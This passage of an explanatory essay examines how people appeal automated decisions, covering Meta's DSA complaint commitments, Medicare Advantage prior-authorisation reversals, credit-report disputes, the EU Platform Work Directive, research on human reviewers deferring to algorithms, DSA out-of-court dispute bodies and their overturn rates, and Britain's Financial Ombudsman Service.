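An appeal can bring in new information only if the complainant has a way to submit it. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*). The appeal forms did not appear to allow explanations or supporting evidence, according to a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. The potter could tell Meta that she disagreed but could not attach the business registration that would have cleared her.

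Meta offered to change this, and the Commission made the offer legally binding on 30 November 2026 (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Meta has four months to comply. It will let users explain their complaint in a text box and attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). People reporting illegal content will reach the form in two clicks, down from between 11 and 20.

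The commitments do not specify who will read the three files. In *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, a report for the German site netzpolitik.org, Ströbele Romero (2026) writes that Meta apparently uses automation for complaints as well as for the original suspensions. Martha Dimitratou of Repro Uncensored, an organisation that monitors online censorship, told the site that it had documented more than 700 cases across Europe in 2026. She wants Meta to explain who checks the evidence and what part automation plays, and the Commission to press for deadlines for lifting wrongful suspensions.

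The Commission accepted the commitments, which spared Meta a possible fine. It told Ströbele Romero that closing this part of the case does not mean it has found Meta compliant. It has no other case open on Meta's moderation or complaint handling. The attachments are still a real improvement for someone like the potter, but only if somebody opens them.

### Medicare Advantage

American health insurance has better figures on how many people appeal. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that older and disabled Americans can choose instead of the government's own Medicare scheme. The plans often require prior authorisation, meaning the insurer must approve a treatment before the patient has it. Insurers use software for some of these decisions and staff for others, and the published figures do not separate the two.

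In 2024 Medicare Advantage plans decided nearly 53 million requests and refused 4.1 million of them, wholly or partly, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and the insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of those. So the insurers reversed about 380,000 refusals, fully or partly, and about 3.6 million were never appealed.

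The newest figures, for 2025, cover only non-urgent requests to the largest insurers, so they are not directly comparable with the 2024 figures. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12% of requests and reversed 67% of the refusals that people appealed. The reversal rate was 47% in Medicaid managed care, which serves people on low incomes, and 43% in the marketplace plans that people buy for themselves.

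Many of the reversed refusals may have been reasonable when the insurer made them. KFF points out that the doctor may not have supplied the documents needed to justify the treatment until the appeal. In that case the software or clerk applied the rule correctly to an incomplete file, but the patient still waited for care.

Automatic outside review may explain part of the gap between the three kinds of insurance. If a Medicare Advantage plan upholds its refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. The other two kinds have no automatic outside medical review. The inspector general of the US health department has suggested that Medicare Advantage plans review more carefully the first time because an outsider may read the file. This is plausible, but the patients and treatments also differ. Federal guidance also tells insurers to include external reviews in the reversal figure,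 so outside reviewers may have made some of the reversals counted in the 67%.

Reversal rates also vary between insurers. In 2024 Centene reversed 95.5% of appealed refusals and Kaiser 51.0%. Centene's rate suggests that many of the refusals it reversed were either poorly decided or based on incomplete files, but the figures don't show which.

### When machines handle the dispute

Credit agencies in the United States have had a legal deadline for investigating disputes for decades. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a person who finds a mistake in a credit report can dispute it with the agency free of charge. The agency must investigate within 30 days, or 45 if the person sends more information during that time. Within five business days, it must pass the dispute to the company that supplied the entry, such as a bank or debt collector, which must also investigate. If the entry turns out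 to be wrong, or nobody can verify it in time, the agency must correct or delete it.

As written, this process is close to ideal for someone whose report shows another person's debt, but the large agencies handle most disputes through an electronic exchange called e-OSCAR. The agency reduces the complaint to a short code, such as one meaning "not mine", sometimes adds a line of text, and sends it to the supplier. The supplier compares the entry with its own records and replies that it has verified the debt or changed it.

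When the woman with the similar name disputes the debt, the debt collector's system compares her credit report with the collector's own records. The collector created the false entry, so its records contain the same mistaken match, and the system verifies the debt. The agency then tells her that it has investigated, although the check showed only that the two records agree. American courts have long required more than this. In *Cushman v. Trans Union* (1997), a federal appeals court held that an agency cannot meet its duty by "merely parroting" what its source tells it.

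In 2012 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US regulator for consumer finance, reported in *Key Dimensions and Processes in the U.S. Credit Reporting System* that the three big agencies resolved about 15% of disputed items themselves. They sent the other 85% to the suppliers, generally without the documents that consumers had posted. The system for sending disputes to suppliers can now carry attachments, but in January 2025 the bureau fined Equifax, one of the three agencies, $15 million after finding that it had disregarded consumers' documents and let errors it had already deleted return to their files.

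Disputing a credit report works for many people. In a Federal Trade Commission study of 1,001 consumers, reported to Congress in 2012, about a quarter disputed an error that could have affected their credit score, and four in five of those got some change to a report. The researchers had helped them find the errors, and most people don't have that help. The commission later returned to 121 participants whose disputes had not fully succeeded, and 84 still believed that their reports contained mistakes, though some were presumably wrong.

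The 30-day rule rewards an agency for answering in time, and the easiest way to do that is to confirm the original decision automatically. A platform that invites users to attach three files could end up doing the same.

### Two weeks for platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) is stricter. It covers the roughly 43 million people in the EU who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The staff who oversee the software must have the training and authority to override it, and the platform may not dismiss or punish them for doing so. Without this protection, staff would have good reason to agree with the software to avoid a reprimand.

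Article 11 sets out the appeal and is one of the few legal provisions to combine correction, compensation and prevention. Suppose a platform's software suspends a courier for allegedly faking a delivery. The platform must give her written reasons by the day the suspension begins, and a contact person who can discuss the facts with her. If she asks for a review, it must send a precise and substantiated written reply within two weeks. If the suspension infringed her rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, compensate her. It must also take steps to prevent such decisions in future, including changing or abandoning the system if necessary.

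The platform must reply within two weeks of the request but rectify the decision within two weeks of making it, so the deadline for rectifying can pass before the reply is due. If the courier asks ten days after the decision, the platform can reply on day 24, ten days after the deadline for restoring her account. Article 11 also excludes people who count as business users under a 2019 EU regulation, and these may include some self-employed workers.

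A bigger problem is that most of these workers cannot use the directive yet. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law, but only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so on time (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of it, and about ten other countries had finished consultations or published work plans. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) counted eight countries without even a draft, including Germany. Workers generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until their country has adopted it, so a courier in Milan may have a right to a reply within two weeks that a courier in Berlin lacks.

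There is some sign that people need a way to appeal. Simet and Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch cite the organisation's survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared. They also report that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for dismissing drivers through automated systems, a much larger penalty than the German fines over credit-card refusals.

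### Do human reviewers catch the machine's errors?

All these laws rely on a person noticing when the software is wrong. Experiments suggest that people often don't, at least when they see the software's answer first.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made the suggestion wrong for 12 of the 40 images in the main test. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group rated 82% and 46% correctly. So even very experienced specialists, who examined the images themselves, gave the wrong rating to more than half of the images with wrong suggestions.

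Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment closer to the case of the woman's loan in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They had 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either an AI system that discriminated or one designed to be fair. The professionals followed both equally often, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

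People may defer to advice whatever its source. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, gave 605 people in the Netherlands a prediction to use in a personnel decision, telling some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. They found no evidence that people followed the prediction more when told it came from an algorithm. If that holds generally, a reviewer may be as inclined to confirm a colleague's refusal as an algorithm's.

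The most encouraging evidence comes from a technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff see a risk score when deciding which hotline calls to investigate. For a time, the system showed some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with the scores they should have seen. It found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. However, they also had the caller's account and past records, whereas a reviewer with only a score has nothing to compare it with.

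### The case against human review

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms in government, uses evidence of this kind and a review of 41 oversight policies to argue that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies require. Human oversight does not fix the errors, but promising it makes a faulty system easier to adopt and defend. Blame for a bad outcome then tends to fall on the front-line employee who approved it, when the fault may lie with the officials who bought the system. Green proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all and show by experiment that their proposed oversight works, and that the public then review the plan.

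In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) also objects that humans are biased and inconsistent too, and that a person might be better off with a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. For appeals, this means the DSA's ban could sometimes do harm. A capable model that reads all three of the potter's files may well judge her case better than a moderator who has 40 seconds.

Defenders of appeals can reasonably reply that the policies in Green's survey mostly put a human next to the machine while it decides, and that the experiments test something similar. Overseers who watch every decision in a system with a 2% error rate will find 49 correct decisions for each wrong one, and their attention drifts. With a complaint, the reviewer has a particular decision to examine, and in the worked example at the start, half of the complaints concerned wrong decisions. The complainant may also bring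 facts that the software never had, such as proof of mistaken identity, and the reviewer can then judge the case better than the software. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that human–AI teams on average did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone, but tended to do better where the human alone outperformed the AI.

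Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) reply more generally in *Humans in the Loop* that lawmakers can want a human in the process for several purposes, such as correcting errors, giving reasons or treating people with respect, and that a person well placed to serve one purpose may be useless for another. They want the law to specify the person's role and equip them for it. Much of Green's point still stands, since few laws do this.

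The charge that review lends legitimacy is harder to test. Users may not be reassured by it. Kristen Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), in *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"*, tested different forms of appeal in a simulated account suspension. None made the decision seem fairer or more trustworthy than having no appeal. Regulators may be easier to reassure. The Commission presented the 50 million reversals as a success of the DSA, though they could also be read as 50 million decisions that platforms should not have made.

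### Making an appeal more than a repeat

Under Medicare Advantage rules, an appeal must be decided by someone who took no part in the refusal, and by a doctor with suitable expertise if the refusal was based on a judgment about medical need. Neither the DSA nor the Platform Work Directive expressly requires a different person to review the decision. Under the directive, a human has already approved the courier's suspension, and the same person could review it.

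A new reviewer may still start from the machine's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested ways to prevent this with 199 participants, such as asking them to decide before they saw the AI's recommendation. These measures reduced reliance on wrong recommendations more than explanations did, although participants liked them less. An organisation could easily apply the same idea by showing the reviewer the complaint and the documents before the score.

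New evidence helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it, and at the credit agencies it did not. In a case of mistaken identity, the reviewer also needs evidence from outside the disputed record. The original loan contract would be enough, because it gives the debtor's date of birth.

An answer that gives reasons shows whether anyone did this. The woman learns nothing from "We have verified the debt", but if the collector writes "The contract gives a date of birth of 4 March 1961", she can see at once that it has the wrong person, and an outside reviewer has something to check.

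Missing a deadline needs to have a consequence, and the choice of consequence affects the quality of the review. A credit agency must delete an entry it cannot verify within 30 days, which protects the consumer from delay but encourages the agency to verify entries quickly without checking them properly. A Medicare Advantage plan must send a case to the independent reviewer if it misses its appeal deadline or upholds a refusal, so it cannot avoid outside review by stalling or by confirming its own decision without scrutiny.

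## Independent review of platform decisions under the Digital Services Act

The DSA also provides for outside review, but users have to seek it out and platforms don't have to follow the result. Under Article 21, the potter who lost her Instagram account can take her case to a dispute settlement body, an independent organisation that reviews platforms' moderation decisions. She can do this without first appealing to Instagram, and she can still go to court afterwards.

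Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, counted eleven certified bodies, all free for users. They are affiliated with the Digital Trust and Safety Partnership, an industry group that represents platforms in talks with the bodies, and platforms pay the bodies' fees. Most of the data comes from the bodies, which earn those fees and so benefit from showing that users need them.

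### From complaint to ruling

Each EU country's Digital Services Coordinator, the regulator responsible for the DSA, certifies dispute settlement bodies for up to five years. A body must have the necessary expertise and fair rules of procedure, and be independent of platforms and users, including financially. It may not tie its reviewers' pay to the outcome of cases. A body certified in one country can serve users in all 27, but it chooses which platforms, languages and kinds of dispute it covers. The potter needs one that handles Instagram suspensions for fraud in a language she can write in.

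She could use Appeals Centre Europe, which the Irish media regulator certified. The centre's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* sets out the procedure. She fills in a short form, and the centre checks whether the dispute is eligible. It accepts disputes over suspensions from the past six months but excludes hacked accounts, impersonation, copyright and claims that content is illegal. In a suspension case, the centre then asks Instagram for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. A reviewer decides whether Instagram followed its own policies, taking human rights into account. The centre sends the ruling to both sides, and Instagram decides whether to carry it out.

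If, after 30 days, the platform has not supplied the material needed for the review, the centre may make a default decision in the complainant's favour. If the disputed content is still online, the centre can also follow the complainant's link and judge the content directly.

The DSA gives a dispute body 90 days from receiving a complaint to make a ruling, and up to 90 more if the case is highly complex. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average, and individual cases took between two weeks and three months. Bodies spend part of that time waiting for platforms. *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026), a position paper by ODS Network, an association of ten dispute bodies, gives the example of a body that asks for information within a week while the platform works to its own standard of 28 days. After two weeks the body starts to write a decision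 without the information, which arrives just before the decision goes out.

### 59% or 88%

Between April 2025 and March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible. It made 10,285 decisions. Its reviewers overturned the platform's decision in 1,714 cases and upheld it in 1,193. In the other 7,378 cases the platform did not supply the material, and the complainant won by default.

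The same figures produce two very different rates:

Reviewed cases only: 1,714 ÷ (1,714 + 1,193) = 59%

Defaults counted as wins: (1,714 + 7,378) ÷ 10,285 = 88%

The 59% is the overturn rate. The 88% is the share of complainants who received a favourable ruling, whether because the centre found an error or because the platform missed a deadline. That share would rise to 100% if every platform stopped answering the centre, even if all their decisions were correct.

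Platforms supplied the material far more often in some kinds of dispute than in others, so the 59% does not represent the whole caseload either.

| Complaint | Reviewed | Overturned after review | Default decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform left reported content up | over 2,100 | 63% | about 1,100 |
| Platform removed the user's content | nearly 600 | 52% | about 1,200 |
| Platform suspended the user's account | under 150 | 35% | about 5,000 |

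(The last number is what remains after subtracting the other two kinds, and it includes a few disputes about pages and groups.)

If the centre had also reviewed all the default cases, and had overturned the same share of each kind of case as it did among those it reviewed, the overall overturn rate would have been about 47%. This estimate is rough because it applies a rate from fewer than 150 suspensions to about 5,000 others. Platforms may also have withheld material most often where their decisions were weakest, which would make the true rate higher.

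The figure also depends on who complains. Three organisations in Slovakia, Poland and Belgium that campaign against hate speech or monitor the media brought more than 1,000 of the disputes the centre reviewed. The centre overturned the platform's decision in 68% of them. Organisations like these presumably know the platforms' rules and pick clear violations, so their success rate is a poor guide to an ordinary user's chances.

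Appeals Centre Europe reported in 2025 that it had received nearly 10,000 disputes in its first ten months. Its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) gives 43,000 disputes for the year to September 2026 and more than 65,000 since November 2024. The centre more than doubled its review team and shortened its average turnaround by two weeks. It overturned 74% of the decisions it was able to review, up from 59%.

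This doesn't necessarily mean that platforms have become less accurate, because a larger share of scam cases would raise the overall rate even if platforms had handled every type of content as before. The earlier report covered only 45 reviewed complaints about scams that platforms had left up. The new one covers more than 1,000, and the centre found that the content broke the platform's rules in 86% of them, according to Irish Legal News' *Appeals Centre Report shows social media platforms failing to remove fraud*.

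### Suspended accounts

Suspending an account can harm a user far more than deleting a post, especially if she sells through the account. Yet platforms supplied the material in fewer than 150 of the more than 5,000 eligible suspension disputes that Appeals Centre Europe had received by March 2026. Meta sent it in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 cases about Facebook and Instagram.

When a user disputes a suspension, it can be hard to establish what there is to review. A removed post is a single item with an address, but a suspension may follow from months of strikes, the penalties that platforms record for individual violations, or from technical signals that involve no post. Suspended users often can't open their accounts to look up what they posted or what the platform told them. Platforms sometimes reply that they cannot find the content, although the centre says these users had supplied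 every detail the platforms had agreed was necessary. In other cases, platforms send the user's profile description, which is of little use.

Some of this may be a real technical problem. Eder, Russo and colleagues point out in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that some platforms have trouble tracing a moderation decision through their own systems and compiling a user's record of violations. Two of the five authors work for User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin. The other three work for Tremau, which sells content moderation software and would benefit if platforms upgraded.

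Platforms also deny that many suspensions fall under Article 21. The article covers decisions that information a user provided, such as a post or a profile, is illegal or breaks the platform's rules. Some platforms say they suspended the account because of the user's behaviour instead. The ODS Network accepts this argument for phishing, spreading malware, logging in from a blocked device, and running several accounts to inflate engagement without posting anything that breaks the rules. It objects when platforms use it against people suspended for a series of posts, or for impersonation, which normally consists of a misleading name, picture and posts. The ODS Network says the argument has kept thousands of cases out of dispute settlement.

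The potter could easily receive this answer. In one sample reply that the network reproduces, the platform cites its policies on "account integrity and authenticity" but names no post, specific rule or evidence. If Instagram replied to the centre like this, nobody outside Meta could tell whether its software had mistaken a busy week of sales for fraud. The network wants regulators to confirm that a platform must support such a refusal with evidence from the case.

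A review of the last post alone can also miss the mistake. In a made-up example, suppose a platform suspends users after five strikes, and each strike has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so 41% of suspensions are based on at least one wrong strike. A perfect reviewer who sees only the last post would find an error in 10% of suspensions. The network argues that users are entitled to a review of every post that led to a strike, which would require platforms to supply much more material than they do now.

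Delay is also a problem because some platforms say data protection law requires them to delete account data after six months. The network wants them to keep the relevant records of a permanent suspension for at least 360 days.

Some platforms also refuse to engage once a temporary restriction has ended. In the network's example, a platform removed a post about an election candidate five days before the vote and restored it two days after. When the user complained to a dispute body, the platform replied that the dispute no longer existed. If Instagram restored the potter's account in January, it could likewise claim that there was no dispute left over her lost Christmas season.

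The centre overturned 35% of the suspensions it could examine, and found that the platform had applied its rules correctly in the other two-thirds or so. TikTok, for instance, had suspended a Dutch user over a post that praised throwing a brick into someone's flat. If the unexamined cases are similar, many of the people who won by default would have lost after a review. A platform therefore has a reasonable case for not restoring 5,000 accounts because of default decisions, but it could have avoided those decisions by sending the material.

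By September 2026, Appeals Centre Europe had noted some improvement in what Meta sent it about suspensions. Google had sent 2 of the more than 850 items the centre requested over the preceding year.

### After the ruling

The DSA requires platforms and dispute bodies to cooperate in good faith, but the bodies cannot impose a settlement. Even if a body rules in the potter's favor, Meta must agree before her account is restored.

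Appeals Centre Europe cannot calculate how often platforms carry out its rulings, because they don't consistently tell it what they did. In one of its case studies, a Czech photographer complained in December 2025 that Facebook had removed an artistic nude in which the nipples were blurred. The centre ruled for the photographer, and Meta restored the picture in March 2026. In another, TikTok left up a news video about the war in Ukraine with an AI-generated voiceover after the centre found that the video broke TikTok's rules. The centre sent platforms more than 1,000 rulings on the complaints from the three organisations, and it knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out.

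User Rights has better figures because it routinely asks platforms about implementation. It received 8,749 cases in 2025 and declared 4,281 of them inadmissible, around half of these because the dispute fell outside Article 21, according to Eder and colleagues. It judged the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the proceedings it concluded. This figure includes cases the complainant won on missing information, so it is more comparable to the 88% at Appeals Centre Europe than to the 59%. Where User Rights carried out a substantive legal review, it disagreed with the platform in 72.1% of cases.

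Eder and colleagues report two measures of outcomes. The first is the share of cases in which the platform ended up treating the content as User Rights thought it should, which was nearly 90% at TikTok and about 13% at Meta. This measure is generous because it includes cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform and nothing had to change. The second is the share of complainants who got what they wanted, either because the platform conceded early or because it carried out a ruling. That share was 69% at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and less than 7% at Meta.

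User Rights has an interest in these numbers, but it applied the same method to each company, so bias alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Differences in the disputes may explain part of the gap. A company that receives mostly default decisions about suspended accounts has more reason to ignore them than one that receives reasoned rulings about individual posts.

Many complainants who succeed do so before any ruling. User Rights first sends the platform the complainant's explanation and invites it to reconsider. Platforms corrected their decisions at this stage in 35.8% of User Rights' completed cases, with a share of more than half at one platform and about 2% at another. The Central European Appeals Hub in Slovakia recorded early corrections in 16 of 165 cases. An early correction is probably the best result a user can hope for, since it is quick and the platform has already agreed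 to it. Appeals Centre Europe now lets users give platforms the same chance to reconsider.

The ODS Network wants regulators to go further and require platforms to state whether they will implement each ruling. A platform could refuse only for a compelling reason specific to the case, such as a clear error by the dispute body, and not merely because it disagreed. The requirement to answer seems easy to justify, since a user deciding whether to sue needs to know whether the platform will comply. Restricting the grounds for refusal is more contentious because it would make the rulings close to binding, although legislators had decided against binding rulings.

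### An experiment with fees

Before the idea behind Article 21 became law, Fiala and Husovec tested it in a laboratory (*Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement*, 2022). Husovec had proposed the mechanism in 2016, so he was evaluating his own idea.

Independent review addresses platforms' incentive to delete content when in doubt. A platform that leaves illegal content up may be liable for it, while one that removes lawful content rarely suffers any consequence. Fiala and Husovec describe a 2004 test in which a researcher posted an out-of-copyright text from 1871 online and demanded its removal on behalf of an invented rights holder. Seven of ten Dutch providers complied. Creators often contest fewer than 1% of removals.

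In the experiment, one participant played a platform and another a content creator, over repeated rounds. The platform received a notice claiming that some content was illegal, and had a strict time limit to keep or remove it. The creator had more time to study the case and could object, at a cost. In the baseline version, whether an objection had any effect was random, with a probability of 25%. The low probability reflected how little attention platforms give to objections, though Fiala and Husovec thought even 25% was rather optimistic.

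In the other version, the creator could pay a non-trivial fee to complain to an external dispute body. If she won, the platform refunded the fee and paid the body, and the ruling was binding.

External review increased the number of correct final decisions without reducing the players' combined profits. Most of the gain came from creators using external review to get wrong decisions reversed. The platforms also relied less on removing everything, but their first decisions became more accurate only in relatively simple cases.

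A refundable fee discourages people who expect to lose. If restoring a post is worth V to the complainant, the fee is f and her chance of winning is p, then complaining is worthwhile when

pV > (1 − p)f, or equivalently p > f ÷ (V + f)

With a post worth €40 to her and a fee of €10, she would complain only if she thought her chance of winning was above 20%. Without a fee, any chance at all justifies the few minutes it takes to fill in the form.

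The rule that the loser pays also rewards platforms for making correct decisions. Suppose two platforms each face 1,000 disputes costing €100, and one loses 300 while the other loses 600 (invented figures). If the loser pays, they owe €30,000 and €60,000. If platforms pay regardless of the outcome, each owes €100,000, and the more accurate one saves nothing by winning more disputes. Eder and colleagues point out that it can still save money if better moderation leads fewer people to complain.

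An earlier version of the study, *Using Experimental Evidence to Design Optimal Notice and Takedown Process* (Fiala and Husovec, 2018), gave platforms another reason to comply by assuming that they would not be liable to the copyright holder for the dispute body's decisions. Article 21 contains no such protection.

### How the user's fee disappeared

The European Commission's first draft of the DSA, in late 2020, followed the fee model from the experiment. According to Sullivan and colleagues, legislators then made the rulings non-binding because experts and policymakers feared that binding ones would amount to a private court system. They also made the user's fee nominal and optional.

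Under the final text, a platform that loses pays all of the body's fees and refunds the user's reasonable expenses. If the platform wins, the user doesn't have to reimburse it unless she manifestly acted in bad faith. In most cases, platforms therefore pay whether they win or lose, as CCIA Europe's *DSA Recommendations on out of court dispute settlement bodies* (2024) notes on behalf of technology companies.

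Competition then removed the optional fee. Users choose which body hears their dispute, and few would pay €10 for something they can get free elsewhere. Appeals Centre Europe announced a €5 fee at its launch but never charged it. The Italian body ADR Center still mentions a €10 fee on part of its website but has dropped it in practice. Hungary's body charged about €10, a rate set by its regulator, until an amended regulation cut the fee to zero in March 2026. The official reason was to remove a barrier to access, but Sullivan and colleagues suspect that competition also contributed, since two other bodies accept disputes in Hungarian.

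When users pay nothing, the loser-pays rule can't work as it did in the laboratory, because the platform has to pay the review body even when it wins. If the body earned money only when platforms lost, it would have an obvious reason to rule against them.

### Volume or access

Sullivan and colleagues object that a fee system that rewards quantity has replaced one designed to improve quality. Users can file weak complaints for free, dispute bodies earn more by processing more of them, and platforms pay the fees. They want an empirical study before the flaw becomes fatal. Jörg Wimmers, a partner at the law firm Taylor Wessing, had warned of a "race to the bottom" when the law was still a draft.

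Nearly half of the disputes at Appeals Centre Europe, and nearly half at User Rights, were found ineligible at the first check, which fits this objection. But a dispute may be ineligible because the body doesn't cover that kind of dispute, or because nobody has settled whether Article 21 covers it, and a fee would solve neither problem.

There is less sign that the bodies favour complainants to attract business. After review, Appeals Centre Europe sided with the platform in about two-thirds of suspension cases, 69% of complaints about misinformation left online, and all 19 complaints about posts that users had reported for selling restricted goods. The ODS Network, whose members are paid per case, says it sees no worrying pattern of abuse in their data and that a user who files many complaints is not necessarily abusing the system.

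On funding, the network replies that its members depend on fee income and that platforms must pay in every dispute, including those that end in default. Without that rule, a platform could deprive a body of income by refusing to send it material. Some platforms already decline to pay after restoring an account in response to a complaint, arguing that the dispute no longer exists. The network also argues that the regulator that certified a body should decide whether its fees are reasonable, and that the question shouldn't be disputed in each case.

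The network says that many users have never heard of dispute settlement. The DSA requires platforms to mention this option when they notify users of a decision and when they answer an appeal. One platform puts the information behind a link labelled "Information for people in the EU". TikTok told the bodies in August 2025 that it expected to improve its notices by the end of the year. Appeals Centre Europe says it has had no reply to a reminder sent that December.

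Few disputes reach independent review compared with the number of internal complaints that platforms reject. Platforms rejected about 115 million internal complaints in the DSA's first two years. Appeals Centre Europe has received 65,000 disputes since it opened, or roughly one for every 1,800 rejected complaints. The periods differ and other bodies also take cases, but even several times as many disputes would leave most people who lost an internal appeal without an independent review. On this evidence, low take-up is a bigger problem for redress than excessive volume, although higher volume costs the platforms more money.

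The experiment offers limited support for bringing back the user's fee. Its participants paid for a ruling that took effect, whereas a user who paid €10 to dispute a Meta decision would have less than a 7% chance of getting what she asked for, judging by results at User Rights. The ODS Network reports that users lack clear ways to reclaim their expenses from platforms, so she might also struggle to recover her money.

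Charging platforms lower fees for early corrections might be a better compromise. The network says that bodies may already charge an adjusted fee when a platform reverses its decision during a dispute. If the discount were large enough, the platform would save money by checking the complaint promptly and fixing an obvious mistake, and the user would still pay nothing. The body would lose some income but have less work.

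### The Commission's study

The European Commission decided in 2025 to commission an outside study of how platforms and dispute bodies work together. MLex's *Online platforms to be focus of EU Commission study* (2025) reported a planned six-month contract worth €60,000. The results came out on 13 November 2026. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA* examines five problem areas:

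- which moderation decisions are eligible for review
- how platforms and dispute bodies exchange information about cases
- how platforms tell users that dispute settlement exists
- what fees the bodies charge
- whether platforms implement the rulings

The study concludes that the system is operational and still developing, but that it needs clearer law, more consistent procedures, compatible technical systems and cooperation in good faith. Its general recommendations, which apply to all five areas, call for shared best practices, structured cooperation and more transparency. It also recommends specific measures in each area for dispute bodies, platforms and regulators. The study does not judge whether any large platform has broken the law, although the European Commission says it will use the findings in supervising these platforms.

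Some improvements need no new legislation. Platforms, dispute bodies, national regulators and the Commission are already negotiating best practices, and the dispute bodies have drafted a list of the material a platform should send for each type of case. If platforms followed such a list, there could be considerably fewer default decisions. It is harder to negotiate which suspensions count as "behaviour", because that depends on what the DSA means, and the dispute bodies have asked regulators to settle it.

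Making the rulings binding would require a change in the law. The European Commission began gathering evidence for an evaluation of the whole DSA on 4 December 2026. *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act* lists out-of-court dispute settlement among the provisions the Commission will assess. Anyone can respond until 22 January 2027, and the Commission aims to finish the evaluation by November 2027.

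## Ombudsman schemes

Parliament created Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service through a law passed in 2000 to settle complaints about banks, lenders, insurers and other financial firms. It is one of the best-developed free routes to redress for people refused or locked out by a bank's software. Once a customer accepts a ruling, the bank must comply with it, whereas Meta can ignore a ruling from a dispute settlement body.

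An ombudsman gathers evidence, whereas a judge in a civil case relies mostly on what the two sides bring. Suppose a bank freezes a customer's account and will not tell her why. She has almost nothing to show a court, but she knows enough to complain to an ombudsman, which is free and does not require a lawyer. The ombudsman's staff then ask the bank for its records. The law lets them demand information, and a court can punish a firm that withholds it.

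An ombudsman also decides complaints by what is fair and reasonable in the circumstances, which is a broader standard than a court applies. The ombudsman considers the law, the regulator's rules and guidance, industry codes and good industry practice, and can therefore uphold a complaint against a bank that hasn't broken any law.

### From the bank's answer to a final decision

The customer first complains to the bank, which has eight weeks to send its final answer, or 15 working days for many complaints about payments. If she is unhappy with the answer, or the deadline passes without one, she can go to the ombudsman service, normally within six months of the answer.

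An investigator collects evidence from both sides and gives a view on who is right and what the firm should do. Either side can reject that view and ask for an ombudsman, who considers the case afresh and issues a final decision. If the customer accepts the decision by its deadline, it binds the firm and a court can enforce it. If she rejects it or doesn't reply, the decision doesn't bind the firm, but she can still sue.

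An ombudsman can order a firm to pay compensation and to put things right in other ways, such as correcting a credit file. The limit on awards was £445,000 for most complaints that arrived in the year to March 2026. Few wrong loan refusals or account blocks would lead to an award close to that limit.

Financial firms fund the service through a compulsory levy and a fee for each case. The fee is £650 once a firm has had three complaints, according to Credit Connect's *FOS complaints hit a two year low following overhaul of rules* (2026), and the firm pays it whether it wins or loses. For small claims the fee matters more than the award. Suppose a customer wants £100 and the bank thinks it has a 30% chance of losing. Letting the case go to the ombudsman costs the bank, on average,

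£650 + 0.3 × £100 = £680

so any settlement below £680 is cheaper, before counting staff time. This gives banks a strong reason to settle early with someone whose card they wrongly blocked. It gives them nearly as strong a reason to pay people with weak complaints, and none to find out whether the software is at fault.

Companies that bring complaints in bulk for a share of the compensation could take advantage of the same calculation. Since April 2025 these professional representatives have had to pay £250 for each case after their first ten in a year, while consumers who complain directly still pay nothing. The charge had a large effect. In 2024/25 the service received 71,682 complaints about irresponsible lending, most of them from professional representatives, who withdrew or abandoned almost half. A year later it received 24,975, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Annual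 Report and Accounts for the year ended 31 March 2026* (2026). Charging these companies rather than their customers seems a better way to discourage weak complaints than the user's fee that was dropped from platform disputes.

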